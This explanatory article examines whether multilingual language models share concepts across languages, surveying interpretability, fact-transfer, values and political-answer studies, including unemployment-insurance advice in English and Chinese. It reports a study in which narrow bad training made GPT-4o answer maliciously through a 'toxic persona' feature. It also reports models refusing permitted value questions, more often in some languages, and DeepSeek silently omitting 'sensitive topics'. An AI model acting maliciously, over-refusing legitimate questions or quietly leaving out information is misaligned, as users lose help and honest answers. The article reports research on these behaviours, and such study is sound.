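Larger models might connect languages that small ones keep apart. Results from the 7-billion-parameter model support this only weakly, and the larger model was no better than the smaller one at transfer between the two copies of English. Nobody has published an experiment that injects facts into the pretraining of a frontier model, which would be many times larger and trained on many times more text. The scores on ECLeKTic are consistent with an effect of size, but a model may also answer correctly because it happened to read the fact in both languages.

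#### Storage and recall

A model may also store a fact in a form usable from all its languages but fail to recall it when asked in some of them. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) measured storage and recall separately for 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it after reading the original passage up to that point, and as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it, two of which gave the answer and asked for the subject. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts but couldn't recall 25–33% of them without first writing out some reasoning, known as thinking. With thinking, models recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but didn't directly know.

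None of the benchmark's question types involves a change of language, so it remains unclear whether problems with recall explain failures between languages. In the table of released models, Gemini 3 Flash transfers more facts when it thinks for longer, which suggests that recall may play a part. But over 95% of its thinking on ECLeKTic is in English, whatever the language of the question, so the gain could come from a more thorough search for the fact or from switching to English, its strongest language.

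The results for invented facts are harder to explain as failures of recall. Calderon and colleagues found that models can often answer a reverse question correctly when it is multiple-choice, even when they can't produce the answer themselves. Gaber and colleagues used multiple-choice questions throughout, and their models still showed almost no benefit from the other language. Those models probably didn't store the facts in a form they could use in the other language.

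The research lacks a test of both words and facts in the same model. One could repeat the patching experiment on everyday nouns in the English–Arabic model that scored 0.9%. If an Arabic state for "book" worked in an English prompt, that would show that a model can share concepts across languages without sharing facts. If it didn't, the model might be too small to have shared concepts, and its failure with facts would be weak evidence about larger models.

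## What can be known about GPT-4o and other closed models

To run a patching experiment, researchers must be able to read and overwrite a model's internal states, and only the developer can do that with a closed model. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and used it as the main model in ChatGPT for more than a year, but has not made its parameters public, so outside researchers cannot run these experiments on it. They can send it text and read its replies, request the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, and see how it splits text into tokens, because OpenAI publishes its tokenizer. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much of the training text was in each language, which makes GPT-4o hard to compare with open models trained on known mixtures of languages.

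Even this limited access is ending. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, according to a company notice (OpenAI, 2026). Developers can still use it through the API, which connects other programs to OpenAI's models, but OpenAI plans to end that access on 14 January 2027 and recommends GPT-6 Luna as a replacement. Some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after that date, but most researchers will be unable to repeat experiments on GPT-4o, and its successors may behave differently.

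### OpenAI's own studies of features

OpenAI's researchers can read its models' internal states, and they have published two studies that use sparse autoencoders. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4, the predecessor of GPT-4o. They mention finding some features that "activate on the same concept in multiple languages". The remark comes from an informal list of interesting features, so it shows that GPT-4 has such features but not how common they are or how much the model depends on them.

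The autoencoder read a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. In other models, features are more specific to one language at that depth than in the middle, so GPT-4's middle layers may share more features across languages. The autoencoder also missed a lot of the layer's information. When the team replaced GPT-4's real states with the reconstructed ones, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. Anyone can use OpenAI's online viewer to look for features that respond to several languages, but an outsider can't switch a feature on or off to see what it does.

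The study of GPT-4o itself, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), is about why a model trained to give bad advice on one subject, such as car maintenance, also gives malicious answers on unrelated subjects. The researchers trained an autoencoder on GPT-4o's middle layer and searched its 2.1 million features for those that became more active after the bad training. Strengthening one of them, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it suppressed the misbehaviour in the retrained versions.

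Those experiments show that OpenAI has the tools to test the three views, though the results don't favour any of them. OpenAI could use the same autoencoder to list the features active for "unemployment insurance" in English and in Finnish, then change the shared ones and see whether the answers change in both languages. Anthropic has published a comparison of this kind for its closed model Claude 3.5 Haiku.

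### The same mistakes in different languages

Correct answers in two languages are poor evidence of shared concepts, because a model with separate knowledge for each language would also give matching answers whenever both were right. Matching mistakes are better evidence. Suppose a question has ten equally likely wrong answers. If a model's errors in English and Finnish were unrelated, then when it was wrong in both languages, it would give the same wrong answer only a tenth of the time. A much higher rate would suggest that the errors have a common source.

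Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs*, used this idea to test GPT-4o. They found that it makes consistent mistakes whatever the language or exact wording of the prompt. This is probably the most direct behavioural evidence that GPT-4o's languages draw on common information. It isn't conclusive, because some wrong answers are usually more tempting than others. People may believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia whether they write in Finnish or English, and a model could learn this mistake separately from each language. The same arbitrary error in every language, such as one wrong digit in the length of a river, would be better evidence.

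Wolfram and Schein also found that GPT-4o often gave inconsistent results when substantially different prompts relied on the same information. As a hypothetical example, a model might give the same wrong length for a river in English and Finnish, but contradict that length when comparing the river with another. They suggest that GPT-4o may not have a single universal model of the world. A difference between its answers in two languages is therefore weak evidence that it represents concepts differently in each, unless that difference is larger than the one between two ways of asking in the same language.

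### Questions about values

Questions of value have no correct answer, so a model's answers to them in two languages can't match simply because both are correct. For *Do AIs think differently in different languages?*, Piper (2025) wrote 15 questions based on the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs, and paid human translators to put them into French, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi and Chinese. She asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp each question three times in English and in each of the five other languages, for a total of 810 answers.

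Most of the answers were very similar across languages. In every language, the models strongly disagreed that a son's education should come before a daughter's. Refusals varied more by language. The models sometimes declined borderline questions in English and French, and less often in Spanish, but generally answered them in Hindi, Arabic and Chinese.

Open questions also produced more variation. When Piper asked which qualities children should learn, GPT-4o listed good manners, independence and diligence in Chinese, and tolerance, independence and perseverance in English. Chinese culture is a doubtful explanation for the difference, since DeepSeek, a Chinese model, consistently put tolerance first when asked in Chinese. Piper warns against cultural explanations for what is often random variation.

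Three repeats are too few to rule out chance. Suppose a model picks "tolerance" 60% of the time and "manners" 40% of the time, whatever the language. If a researcher asks three times in each of two languages and takes the more common answer in each, the two answers will differ in about 46% of comparisons.

#### Thousands of versions of one question

Labat, Ollion and Yvon (*Polyglots or Multitudes?*, 2026) accounted for random variation by asking each question in 5,760 ways. They took 24 questions from the European Values Study, which human translators had already put into eight languages, and varied the order of the answers, the labels beside them and the last character of the prompt. They tested more than thirty models, all open, so GPT-4o was not among them. Only seven were consistent enough for the full test.

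To measure the effect of language, they used mutual information:

I(R; L) = H(R) − H(R | L)

H(R) is the entropy of the model's responses, which measures in bits how unpredictable they are. H(R | L) is the average entropy that remains once one knows the language of the question. If a model always agrees in four languages and always disagrees in the other four, H(R) is 1 bit and H(R | L) is 0, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If it agrees half the time in every language, knowing the language doesn't help predict the response, so the mutual information is 0.

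When answers were grouped into agree, neutral and disagree, the average ranged from 0.19 bits for Llama-3.1-70B to 0.35 bits for Qwen2.5-7B. Measured against each model's average entropy, language accounts for roughly a sixth to a third of the variation in its answers. The order of the options also affected the answers, but language was more informative in all seven models after an adjustment for the number of possible orders.

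The averages hide large differences between questions. All seven models disagreed in all eight languages that men should be favoured over women for jobs. On whether people need a job to develop their talents, Qwen2.5-72B's most common answer was "agree" in three languages, neutral in four and "disagree" in one. So the same model can appear to have one set of values or several, depending on the question.

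#### Newer closed models

*Do frontier LLMs still express different values in different languages?* (2026) later tested closed models on a finer scale. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and a smaller model from each company scored topics from 0 to 100 for how important and positive they are for society. Each model was prompted 20 times per topic in each of four languages. Arabic prompts generally lowered the scores for homosexuality, premarital sex and abortion, and raised those for religion. Scores for gender equality, democracy and free speech were comparatively stable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to answer all 20 times in Hindi.

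On average, the standard deviation between languages was 6.0 points for GPT-5.4 and 6.9 for Opus 4.6. Chance alone is unlikely to explain differences this large. If single scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, for example, averages of 20 scores would have a standard deviation of only about 2. But the differences didn't always match cultural stereotypes. Chinese prompts, for instance, produced relatively high scores for homosexuality in both models.

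These results are compatible with Piper's, because an agree-or-disagree format can hide a real shift. A model whose support for something falls from 80 to 70 will still choose "agree". Political questions may bring out larger differences, since Osmonbekov (2026) reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave researchers more Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese than in English.

### Cultural shifts between English and Chinese

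Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, found more systematic differences. They gave psychological tests to GPT and to ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, collecting 100 answers in English and 100 in Chinese for each measure. In Chinese, the models' answers put more weight on relationships and context. For example, the models were more likely to attribute a person's behaviour to the situation instead of to personality. They also rated it more likely that two fighting kindergarteners would become lovers as adults. GPT tended to choose an insurance slogan about the customer's family in Chinese and one about the customer's own peace of mind in English.

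In *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently*, the researchers told Dolan (2026) that the GPT model was gpt-4-1106-preview, which is older than GPT-4o. They describe the effects as medium to large by the standards of behavioural science.

Asking a model the same question a hundred times measures its answer to that question precisely, but doesn't show that other questions on the same theme would give the same result. Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of "cultural tendencies" in LLMs*, object that most of the tasks had only 4 to 12 items. They wrote 30 to 60 new items for each of four main experiments and ran them on eight newer models, including GPT-4.1 but not GPT-4o. They found no overall effect of the prompt's language in any of these experiments and conclude that the original tendencies were artefacts of particular models and tasks.

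Their own results are consistent with a smaller effect. They ran four experiments on each of eight models and report a significant effect of language in seven of the 32 combinations. If language had no effect, we would expect one or two significant results by chance at the usual 5% threshold. Two of the seven are for GPT-4.1.

Sun and Wang also could not replicate the test exactly, because Lu and colleagues had not released their items. In the task about the causes of behaviour, Sun and Wang told the models to answer as an average Chinese person in both English and Chinese. Lu and colleagues had found that a similar instruction made English answers resemble Chinese ones, so the task should show little difference between the languages even if the original result is correct. Three of the eight models still showed a difference. The shifts are therefore probably real in some models and tasks,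 but too uneven to support a general claim about how a model "thinks" in Chinese.

### Advice about other people

Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, tested practical advice in a larger study that included GPT-4o. They took 600 online forum questions about problems with friends, family, partners and colleagues, and machine-translated them from English into 12 other languages. Eight models, among them GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, had to choose one of three kinds of action for each question. For comparison, the models also answered the questions in English while playing a native speaker of each of the other languages.

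| Recommended action | English | Question and answer in another language | English, as a native speaker of another language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confront the person or go to an authority | 34.1% | 28.8% | 32.3% |
| Try a less direct approach | 52.0% | 57.6% | 53.4% |
| Step back or avoid contact | 13.9% | 13.5% | 14.3% |

Using another language reduced confrontation by 5.3 percentage points. This figure combines all eight models, so it doesn't show how much GPT-4o's responses changed.

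The last column tests whether a model gives different advice in Korean only because it assumes that the person asking is Korean. Telling the model in English to answer as a Korean produced only about a third of the reduction, 1.8 points out of 5.3. Something else about working in the other language seems to matter, although a real Korean question may also suggest more about its writer than a one-line role does.

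In most languages, models chose confrontation less often in the language itself than when playing a native speaker in English. Machine translation could explain part of this difference. Won and Hu chose each translation from 32 candidates by translating them back into English and comparing the results with the original. They then repeated the analysis with only the closest matches, which left 139 questions in Japanese and 463 in Spanish, and the direction of the difference stayed the same in all 12 languages. Bad translations are therefore unlikely to be the only cause, but even a faithful translation can sound more formal or polite than the original.

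### What the answers leave open

When a model gets the same question in two languages, each pattern of answers has several possible causes inside the model. The table lists the main ones.

| Answers | Possible cause | Test | Can outsiders run it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Both languages use one concept | Swap the concept's internal state between languages | No |
| Same | Later training taught the same answer in every language | Compare the model with its version before that training | No |
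| Same | The model reasons in English and translates the result | Turn reasoning off, or require it in the language of the question | Partly |
| Different | Each language has its own version of the concept | Remove the language marker, then swap the internal states | No |
| Different | The concept is shared, but the model adapts the answer to the language | Run the same swap, which should leave the answer unchanged | No |
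| Different | The translation changed the question | Use several independent translations, and rewordings within one language | Yes |
| Different | The model understands one language less well | Ask comprehension questions in both languages | Yes |
| Different | Answers vary by chance | Repeat each question many times | Yes |

#### Later training

After pretraining, developers train a model further to give the kinds of answers they want. This can make its answers agree across languages even if it has a separate concept of fairness in each one. The value studies fit this explanation fairly well. Piper, Labat and colleagues, and the test of GPT-5.4 all found stable answers on gender equality, where developers have an obvious reason to train for a particular answer. Labat and colleagues suggest that such training may cover some values and not others, though they also consider incomplete alignment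 between languages as an explanation.

Comparing a model before and after this training would help, but OpenAI doesn't offer the public a version of GPT-4o without it. Open models don't fully solve the problem, because all seven models that passed Labat and colleagues' consistency test had already had the additional training. Their answers can't show what the languages had in common beforehand.

#### Reasoning in English

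Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. Piper asked most of her questions through the API, but when she tried a few in the chat window, she noticed Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoning in English and then translating its final answer. A model with completely separate concepts of duty in English and Hindi would still give matching answers in the two languages if it always reasoned in English, because it would use its English concept for questions in either language.

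GPT-4o normally answers without a separate reasoning stage, so its consistency is harder to explain this way than Claude's. This explanation will be harder to rule out for OpenAI's later reasoning models, because the company doesn't publish their full reasoning. A researcher can ask such a model to reason in Hindi but can't confirm that it did.

Reasoning in English might also explain why Sun and Wang found so little effect of language. Gemini 2.5 and Grok 4, which reason before answering, showed no effect in any of the four main experiments, while GPT-4.1, which doesn't, showed an effect in two. But Claude Sonnet 4, which can answer with or without reasoning first, also showed no effect, so the pattern is only suggestive.

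Written reasoning differs from the English words that the logit lens finds in the middle layers of Llama 2, which appear while the model is still computing a single token. The middle layers of a closed model could also contain such English words even if the model wrote no English. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn't culturally neutral, research finds*, an article about the work of Lu and colleagues, says that GPT and ERNIE don't translate Chinese prompts but process them directly in Chinese. The article gives no evidence for this, and nobody could establish it from the models' answers alone.

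#### Unequal understanding

A model can also give a different answer because it misread the question. Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages*, tested GPT-4o, Grok-3 and DeepSeek-V3 on short passages in 12 languages. In a typical item, the model reads "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary" and is asked whether Mary deceived Lucy. GPT-4o was right 94% of the time in Spanish, 82% in English and 59% in Japanese. Native speakers scored between 94% and 98% in every language, so the Japanese version was not harder for people.

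If GPT-4o gives different advice when a story is in Japanese, it may have misidentified who did what to whom. A researcher can check this by asking it who the people in the story are and what each did, and then compare advice only on stories where it answers correctly in both languages.

English was GPT-4o's sixth-best language in this test, behind Spanish, Catalan, Italian, Chinese and German. That is a little surprising if the model's concepts are centred on English, but it doesn't refute the idea, because performance also depends on how well the model processes the sentence before it represents the concept.

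#### Adapting the answer to the language

If a model's answers still differ between languages after a researcher has ruled out chance, mistranslation and misunderstanding, the model may represent the concept differently in each language, or it may apply one shared concept differently. For example, a model with a single concept of family duty might recommend more deference in Chinese because it infers that the user lives in China. Outsiders can test this by stating the same location in both prompts, such as "I live in Toronto". If the difference disappears, the model was probably adapting its advice to the inferred location.

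They can also separate the language of the question from the language of the answer by asking in Chinese for an answer in English, and vice versa. The difference probably arises while the model reads if the advice depends on the language of the question, and while it writes if the advice depends on the language of the answer. Neither result would show whether the model has one concept or two, because a language marker can affect both reading and writing.

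#### Teaching a closed model something new

Outsiders' one way to do more than ask questions has been fine-tuning, a service through which OpenAI has let customers train versions of its models on their own examples. A researcher could use it to teach GPT-4o invented facts in Finnish and then test them in English, much as Gaber and colleagues did with the models they trained from scratch. Success would show that new information can cross between the two languages. It would be weaker evidence about facts learned in pretraining, since a few thousand examples at the end of training may affect a model differently from text used throughout.

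The opportunity is nearly gone. OpenAI closed the service to new customers in May 2026 and will stop accepting new training jobs from existing ones on 6 January 2027, eight days before GPT-4o shuts down.

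## What differing concepts would mean for policy advice

Differences between a model's concepts would matter for policy advice only if four things were true:

1. The model represents a policy concept, such as unemployment insurance, differently in two languages.
2. The model uses that difference when it works out its advice.
3. The advice changes as a result.
4. The person asking can't see that the advice depends on the language.

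If all four hold, people who ask the same question in different languages unknowingly get different advice. There is plenty of evidence that answers change with the language, and the person asking usually can't tell. But there is very little evidence that differing concepts are the reason.

### How well each step holds up

#### Whether policy concepts differ

The closest studies concern broader concepts. Xu and colleagues found that vectors for fairness and other values differ somewhat between languages, and training a model on a second language can shift where its English concepts fall on contrasts between values. Riemenschneider and Frank included "unemployment" among their 200 concepts, but they measured which neurons respond to it and did not test whether it relates to other concepts differently in each language.

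A model's policy concepts could plausibly differ between languages, because texts in each language mostly describe local institutions. But it is easy to mistake different facts for different concepts. Someone who knows both the German and the American systems has one concept of unemployment insurance and two sets of facts about it. A model could likewise describe different rules in different languages while having only one concept.

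#### Whether the model uses the difference

Testing this requires an intervention on the model's internal states. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) measures political stances in 14 languages and shifts them by changing internal states. *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026) uses a similar method to make a model's political answers vary less between languages. Changing internal states can therefore change political answers, but an intervention can remove a difference between languages without undoing its cause.

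No study seems to have linked a measured difference in a policy concept to a difference in advice. One could do so by swapping the concept's representation between languages and measuring how much of the gap in advice disappears:

share explained = 1 − (gap after the swap / gap before it)

Suppose a model recommends stricter benefit rules in 60% of its Finnish answers and 40% of its English ones. If replacing the Finnish representation of a concept with the English one lowers the Finnish figure to 45%, the gap shrinks from 20 points to 5, and the concept explains 75% of the original gap. The same swap with an unrelated concept should leave the gap roughly unchanged.

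#### Whether the advice changes

A model's advice often differs between languages. Won and Hu found this for personal advice, and the studies of political questions described below also find differences, though their size varies widely. These findings alone don't support the earlier steps in the argument.

#### Whether the person asking can see it

Most people read one answer in one language, so they can't see how it would differ in another. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) point out that users therefore can't protest against the difference or switch providers because of it. They add that public benchmarks and academic audits are almost entirely in English, so outside scrutiny is least likely to reach the users who most need it.

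Some differences between a model's answers in different languages are easier to spot than others. A reader in Germany will probably notice if an answer mentions the US tax authority, but not if it gives slightly more space to the arguments for a policy than to those against it. A bilingual user can ask the same question in both languages, but may mistake random variation for an effect of language.

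### Unemployment insurance in English and Chinese

Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, studied what models do when a question depends on national rules but doesn't name a country. Their 60 prompts, such as "Unemployment insurance and its coverage", dealt with matters including taxes, pensions and workplace safety. They gave each prompt in English and in Chinese to four American and three Chinese models. A bilingual annotator read all 2,520 answers without knowing which model had written them, and recorded which country's rules each one used. A second person independently labelled 150 answers and agreed in 83% of cases.

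The models received the prompts with no further instruction, with an instruction to be helpful and concise, or with an instruction to give a single best answer. These are the results for the first and last of these conditions, with all seven models combined:

| Rules used in the answer | English, no instruction | Chinese, no instruction | English, single answer | Chinese, single answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
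| United States | 23.6% | 1.0% | 74.5% | 2.4% |
| China | 3.6% | 51.0% | 0.7% | 53.3% |
| Another country | 1.2% | 0.2% | 16.0% | 1.0% |
| Several countries | 46.2% | 12.4% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| No particular country | 25.5% | 35.5% | 8.3% | 42.9% |

Without an instruction, English answers usually compared countries or stayed general, while about half of the Chinese answers used China's rules. When the models had to give one answer, three quarters of the English answers used American rules. The difference between the languages went in the same direction in all seven models, so the developer's nationality can't be the main reason for it. The figures combine all 60 topics, so those for unemployment insurance alone may differ.

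Unemployment benefits last up to 26 weeks in most American states and up to 24 months in China. A worker in California who asks about them in Chinese might be given the Chinese limit, plan for two years of payments and receive only six months of them. Yet the model's answers in English and Chinese could each be correct for the country they describe, and both could rest on the same concept of unemployment insurance. The difference in advice would then come entirely from the country the model assumed.

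Script and spelling may also be clues to the country. The Chinese prompts use simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong. The English prompts use the American spelling "labor". Repeating the test with traditional characters and British spelling would show how much the models rely on these details.

Assuming the user is in China is probably right for most people who write in simplified characters. It fails for emigrants and international students, who are also less likely to know the local system well enough to notice the mistake. Naming the assumed country in the answer would at least give them a chance to notice it. Wang and Suresh counted answers that named a country together with answers that only implied one, so their figures don't show how often the assumption was left unstated.

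### Five explanations and how to check them

The country assumed in an answer is only one reason why two answers about unemployment insurance might differ. The table gives a practical check for each main reason.

| Possible cause | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed country | The English answer describes American rules and the Chinese answer Chinese ones | Name the country in both questions |
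| Translation | The Finnish word "työttömyysturva" also covers benefits that aren't insurance | Have someone translate the question back into English, and compare the answers to the two English versions |
| Different source texts | The model has read more about benefit fraud in one language | Give the model the same official document in both conversations |
| Later training | The model has learned to refuse or hedge in one language | Compare refusals, and test the version before that training if it is available |
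| Different concept | The model counts a tax-funded benefit as unemployment insurance in only one language | Describe a scheme in full and ask whether it is unemployment insurance |

Naming the country first makes sense because it is the easiest check and removes what may be the largest difference. The date matters too, since benefit rules change and a model may have been trained on newer texts in one language than in another. Each version of the question also needs several runs.

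Translating a question into English before asking it is a common workaround. It can give Finnish and English speakers more similar answers, but it doesn't show why the answers differed. If the translated question still names no country, translation may also lead the model to assume the user is asking about the United States instead of Finland.

The check for later training is the hardest to apply to a closed model, but some models show their reasoning. Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025), in *Do language models favor their home countries?*, asked DeepSeek to rate world leaders. For China's Xi Jinping, its reasoning routinely mentioned avoiding "sensitive topics" such as Taiwan and Xinjiang, and its final answers left them out. That points to an instruction or a trained habit rather than a gap in its training data. DeepSeek also rated Xi more highly in Chinese than in English, which Chang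 and colleagues attribute partly to the media in each language.

To test for a different concept, a researcher can give the model every relevant fact, so that its answer depends only on whether it applies the term. For example, the prompt could describe a scheme that pays every unemployed person the same amount from general taxation. If the model reliably calls this unemployment insurance in Finnish but not in English, it is using the two terms differently. Even then, only swapping internal states could show whether the concept itself differs.

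### How much political answers vary

#### The balance between two sides

*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) measured how the balance of a model's writing depends on the prompt's language. The study used 11 models, 16 languages and 14 topics, including immigration, healthcare and AI regulation. For each of the 2,464 combinations, the model wrote ten passages in favour of a position, ten against it and ten neutral ones. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish passages in favour from passages against, then used it to place the neutral ones on a scale from −1 (against) to +1 (for).

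How a person words a question can matter much more than the language they ask it in. Differences in wording among the ten prompts within each combination accounted for 88% of the variation in these scores. The other 12% was systematic. Language accounted for 62% of that systematic part, or about 7.5% of the total, and the choice of model for 12% of it.

The effect of language also depended on the topic. No language was uniformly more favourable than another, so adding a fixed amount to every Thai or Spanish score wouldn't correct for the effect. The effect wasn't clearly larger for topics the researchers had classed in advance as questions of value than for technical ones.

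Because the scale is relative, a score can change even if the neutral text doesn't. Suppose the English passages against a policy lie at 0 on some scale, those for it at 10 and the neutral ones halfway, at 5. If the model argues against the policy more mildly in Thai, the Thai passages against it might lie at 4. Neutral text still at 5 would then be much closer to the passages against the policy. The result therefore shows that the relation between a model's neutral and partisan writing varies with the language, but not that the neutral text itself becomes more partisan.

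All eleven models showed a similar pattern across languages and topics. The average of ten models predicted the pattern of the eleventh with a mean correlation of 0.61. This similarity may come from similar training texts or from the translated prompts, which were the same for every model. Replacing one word with a near-synonym, such as "regarding" with "about", moved the score by 0.163 on average, compared with 0.284 for a change of language and 0.085 for a change of model. Repeating the test with a second, independent translation would show how much of the common pattern comes from the wording.

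#### American and Chinese issues

The effect is easier to interpret when the issues involve a dispute between countries. Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, collected 30 issues related to the United States and 30 related to China from news articles. They asked four models to write letters, reports, stories and other texts about them, with 18,000 prompts in each language. Another model judged whether each text supported, criticised or was neutral towards the issue. These are the results for the China-related issues:

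| Model | Supportive, English | Supportive, Chinese | Critical, English | Critical, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 11.2% | 31.3% | 33.4% | 17.9% |
| Llama-3.3 | 11.9% | 22.0% | 39.7% | 32.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16.1% | 38.0% | 34.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen-3 | 12.8% | 39.0% | 27.1% | 10.8% |

Every model was more supportive in Chinese, including the two American ones. On the American issues, the two Chinese models became much more critical in Chinese, while GPT-4o-mini and Llama became slightly more supportive. These totals are hard to interpret as views of the United States, because the "American" issues include cooperation between China and Russia against it.

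Across all 60 issues, language had a slightly larger effect on answers than the model's country of origin. Lim and Röttger measured this with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of answers have the same distribution. The divergence averaged 0.066 between languages and 0.056 between American and Chinese models. Language had the largest effect on subjects such as Xi Jinping's approach to governing and China's response to COVID-19.

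Chinese and English media cover these subjects very differently, so these results fit the idea that models repeat what they have read in each language. Models could do that without having separate concepts in each language.

#### One document in two languages

Smirnov (2026), in *The Language You Ask In*, tried to remove differences in source texts by giving ChatGPT 5.2 the same document and asking for an analysis once in Russian and once in Ukrainian. The document was the English version of a 2019 statement in which Ukrainian civil society groups set out "red lines" for the newly elected president, Volodymyr Zelensky. The two answers agreed on the basic facts, but the Russian one called the signatories a "quasi-elite" engaged in "ideological supervision", while the Ukrainian one called them a professionalised civic elite that acted as a watchdog.

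This example is striking, but it is weak evidence of a regular effect because Smirnov held only one conversation in each language. The model also translated the document before analysing it, so it may have worked partly from two different translations. Even with identical source material, a model draws on what it learned elsewhere about the people in a document. The next step is to repeat each conversation many times and add a version with the names removed.

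#### Votes on real policies

A study of Swiss referendums comes closer to the work of a multilingual government. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave models the official summaries of 48 federal referendums in German, French, Italian and Romansh, and asked them to vote yes or no. The models' votes matched across all four languages in 50% (Mistral) to 98% (GPT-5.4) of the referendums.

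Mistral voted no on 83% of the referendums in German. If it voted no at the same rate in the other languages, regardless of the proposal, its votes would still match in all four about 48% of the time. Its 50% agreement may therefore reflect a tendency to vote no rather than a shared judgement of the proposals across languages. GPT-5.4 matched the actual result in 98% of the referendums. It may have memorized how Switzerland voted, which would make its answers agree across languages whatever its concepts were. Proposals that have not yet gone to a vote would be a better test.

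Romansh has only about 60,000 regular speakers, so some disagreements may also come from the models' poor understanding of the language. Still, the official texts make mistranslated questions less likely than in most other studies. Some models were also much more consistent than others.

#### Comparing models with each other

An organisation that chooses a model for its political balance can also get a different result in each language. Levy Yeyati and colleagues gave five models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, the 62 statements of the Political Compass, a popular questionnaire with an economic and a social scale. Of the ten possible pairs of models, four or five reversed order when the language changed from English to Spanish or French, depending on the language and scale. Some of these reversals were between models with nearly equal scores. Independent translations gave the same broad result,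 but changed the size and sometimes the direction of individual shifts.

*Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reports that models' answers shifted by up to about 0.8 points across 14 languages, on a political compass that runs from −10 to 10. When a prompt told a model to adopt a particular ideology, the language usually did not change which region of the compass its answers fell in. This suggests that the models represent political positions similarly across languages, and that language and translation shift their answers slightly.

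### When a change of opinion carries across languages

Studies disagree on whether models' political answers depend on language. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (Weeber, Ceron and Padó, 2025) found no significant overall difference between answers in English and those in German, French, Spanish or Italian. It used 239 policy statements from websites that help European voters choose a party, and compared the six models, out of 15 screened, that gave stable enough answers. It found only a few differences on particular issues. For instance, answers in German, Spanish and Italian were more favourable to environmental protection than those in English.

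Similar answers in all five languages could mean that a model has one opinion shared across them, or five separate opinions that happen to agree. To find out which, Weeber and colleagues changed the opinions using only English text. The answers in the other four languages should also change if the opinion is shared, but not if the opinions are separate.

They used statements from English-language party manifestos to build 20,000 training examples for a left-leaning version of a model and 20,000 for a right-leaning one. Each example paired a preferred response with a rejected one, and training made the preferred response more likely relative to the other. Half of the preferred responses agreed with the statement and half disagreed, so the model couldn't succeed by always agreeing. They did this for Phi3.5-3B and Llama3.1-8B and then questioned both models in all five languages.

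Opinions moved by almost the same amount in every language. The only significant difference was on the welfare state, in the right-leaning version of Llama. These similar shifts are better evidence of a common basis than matching answers are, because the researchers changed something in one language and saw the effect in the others.

The underlying concepts may still differ between languages. Training could have changed a general leaning to the left or right, which the model then applied to five slightly different concepts of the welfare state. That may also be why opinions carried over easily while the invented facts in Gaber and colleagues' models hardly did. A general leaning affects many answers at once, whereas a new fact has to be linked to one particular name.

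The study is also limited evidence that language makes no difference. Its languages all use the Latin alphabet and are well represented in training data, and the researchers retrained only two fairly small models. Some issues had as few as 16 statements, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. Nobody has run the same test with English and Chinese on disputes between China and the United States, where the differences seem to be largest.

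### Whether a difference is a fault

A correct translation of a question doesn't always mean quite the same thing as the original, so it isn't obvious that a model should give the same answer to both. Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI*, discuss two cases from an earlier survey of English and Japanese speakers. In one, a person who has never skied learns about skiing from books and videos. In the other, a person becomes able to sing well by artificial means, without training. The survey asked whether the first person knows how to ski and whether the second knows how to sing.

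Mizumoto and colleagues put the same cases to several models, after having each model translate the English versions into Japanese. The table shows how often people and three versions of GPT-4o answered yes:

| Who answered | Skiing, English | Skiing, Japanese | Singing, English | Singing, Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 19% | 68% | 79% | 17% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
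| Microsoft Copilot | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-4o outside both products | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 26 of 100 | 0 of 20 |

Most English speakers think knowing how to do something requires being able to do it, while most Japanese speakers think it requires understanding the method. A model that gives the same answer in both languages must therefore disagree with one of these majorities. ChatGPT gave consistent answers across languages, so it disagreed with the Japanese majority about skiing and the English majority about singing. Copilot agreed with the majority in each language, though not in a similar case about swimming.

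Both products used GPT-4o, so Mizumoto and colleagues attribute the difference to the training that OpenAI and Microsoft added later. Hidden instructions in each product could also explain the difference. Different translations might explain why the Japanese answers differed, but not why the English answers about singing did, because both products received the same text for those.

#### The case for consistency

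Suppose a safety rule says that only workers who know how to operate a machine may use it. A worker who has read the manual but never touched the machine might satisfy the literal Japanese translation of the rule but not the English original. If asked whether this worker may use the machine, a model that follows each language's usage could then answer yes in Japanese and no in English. When a rule applies to everyone, people have good reason to expect the same answer whatever language they ask in.

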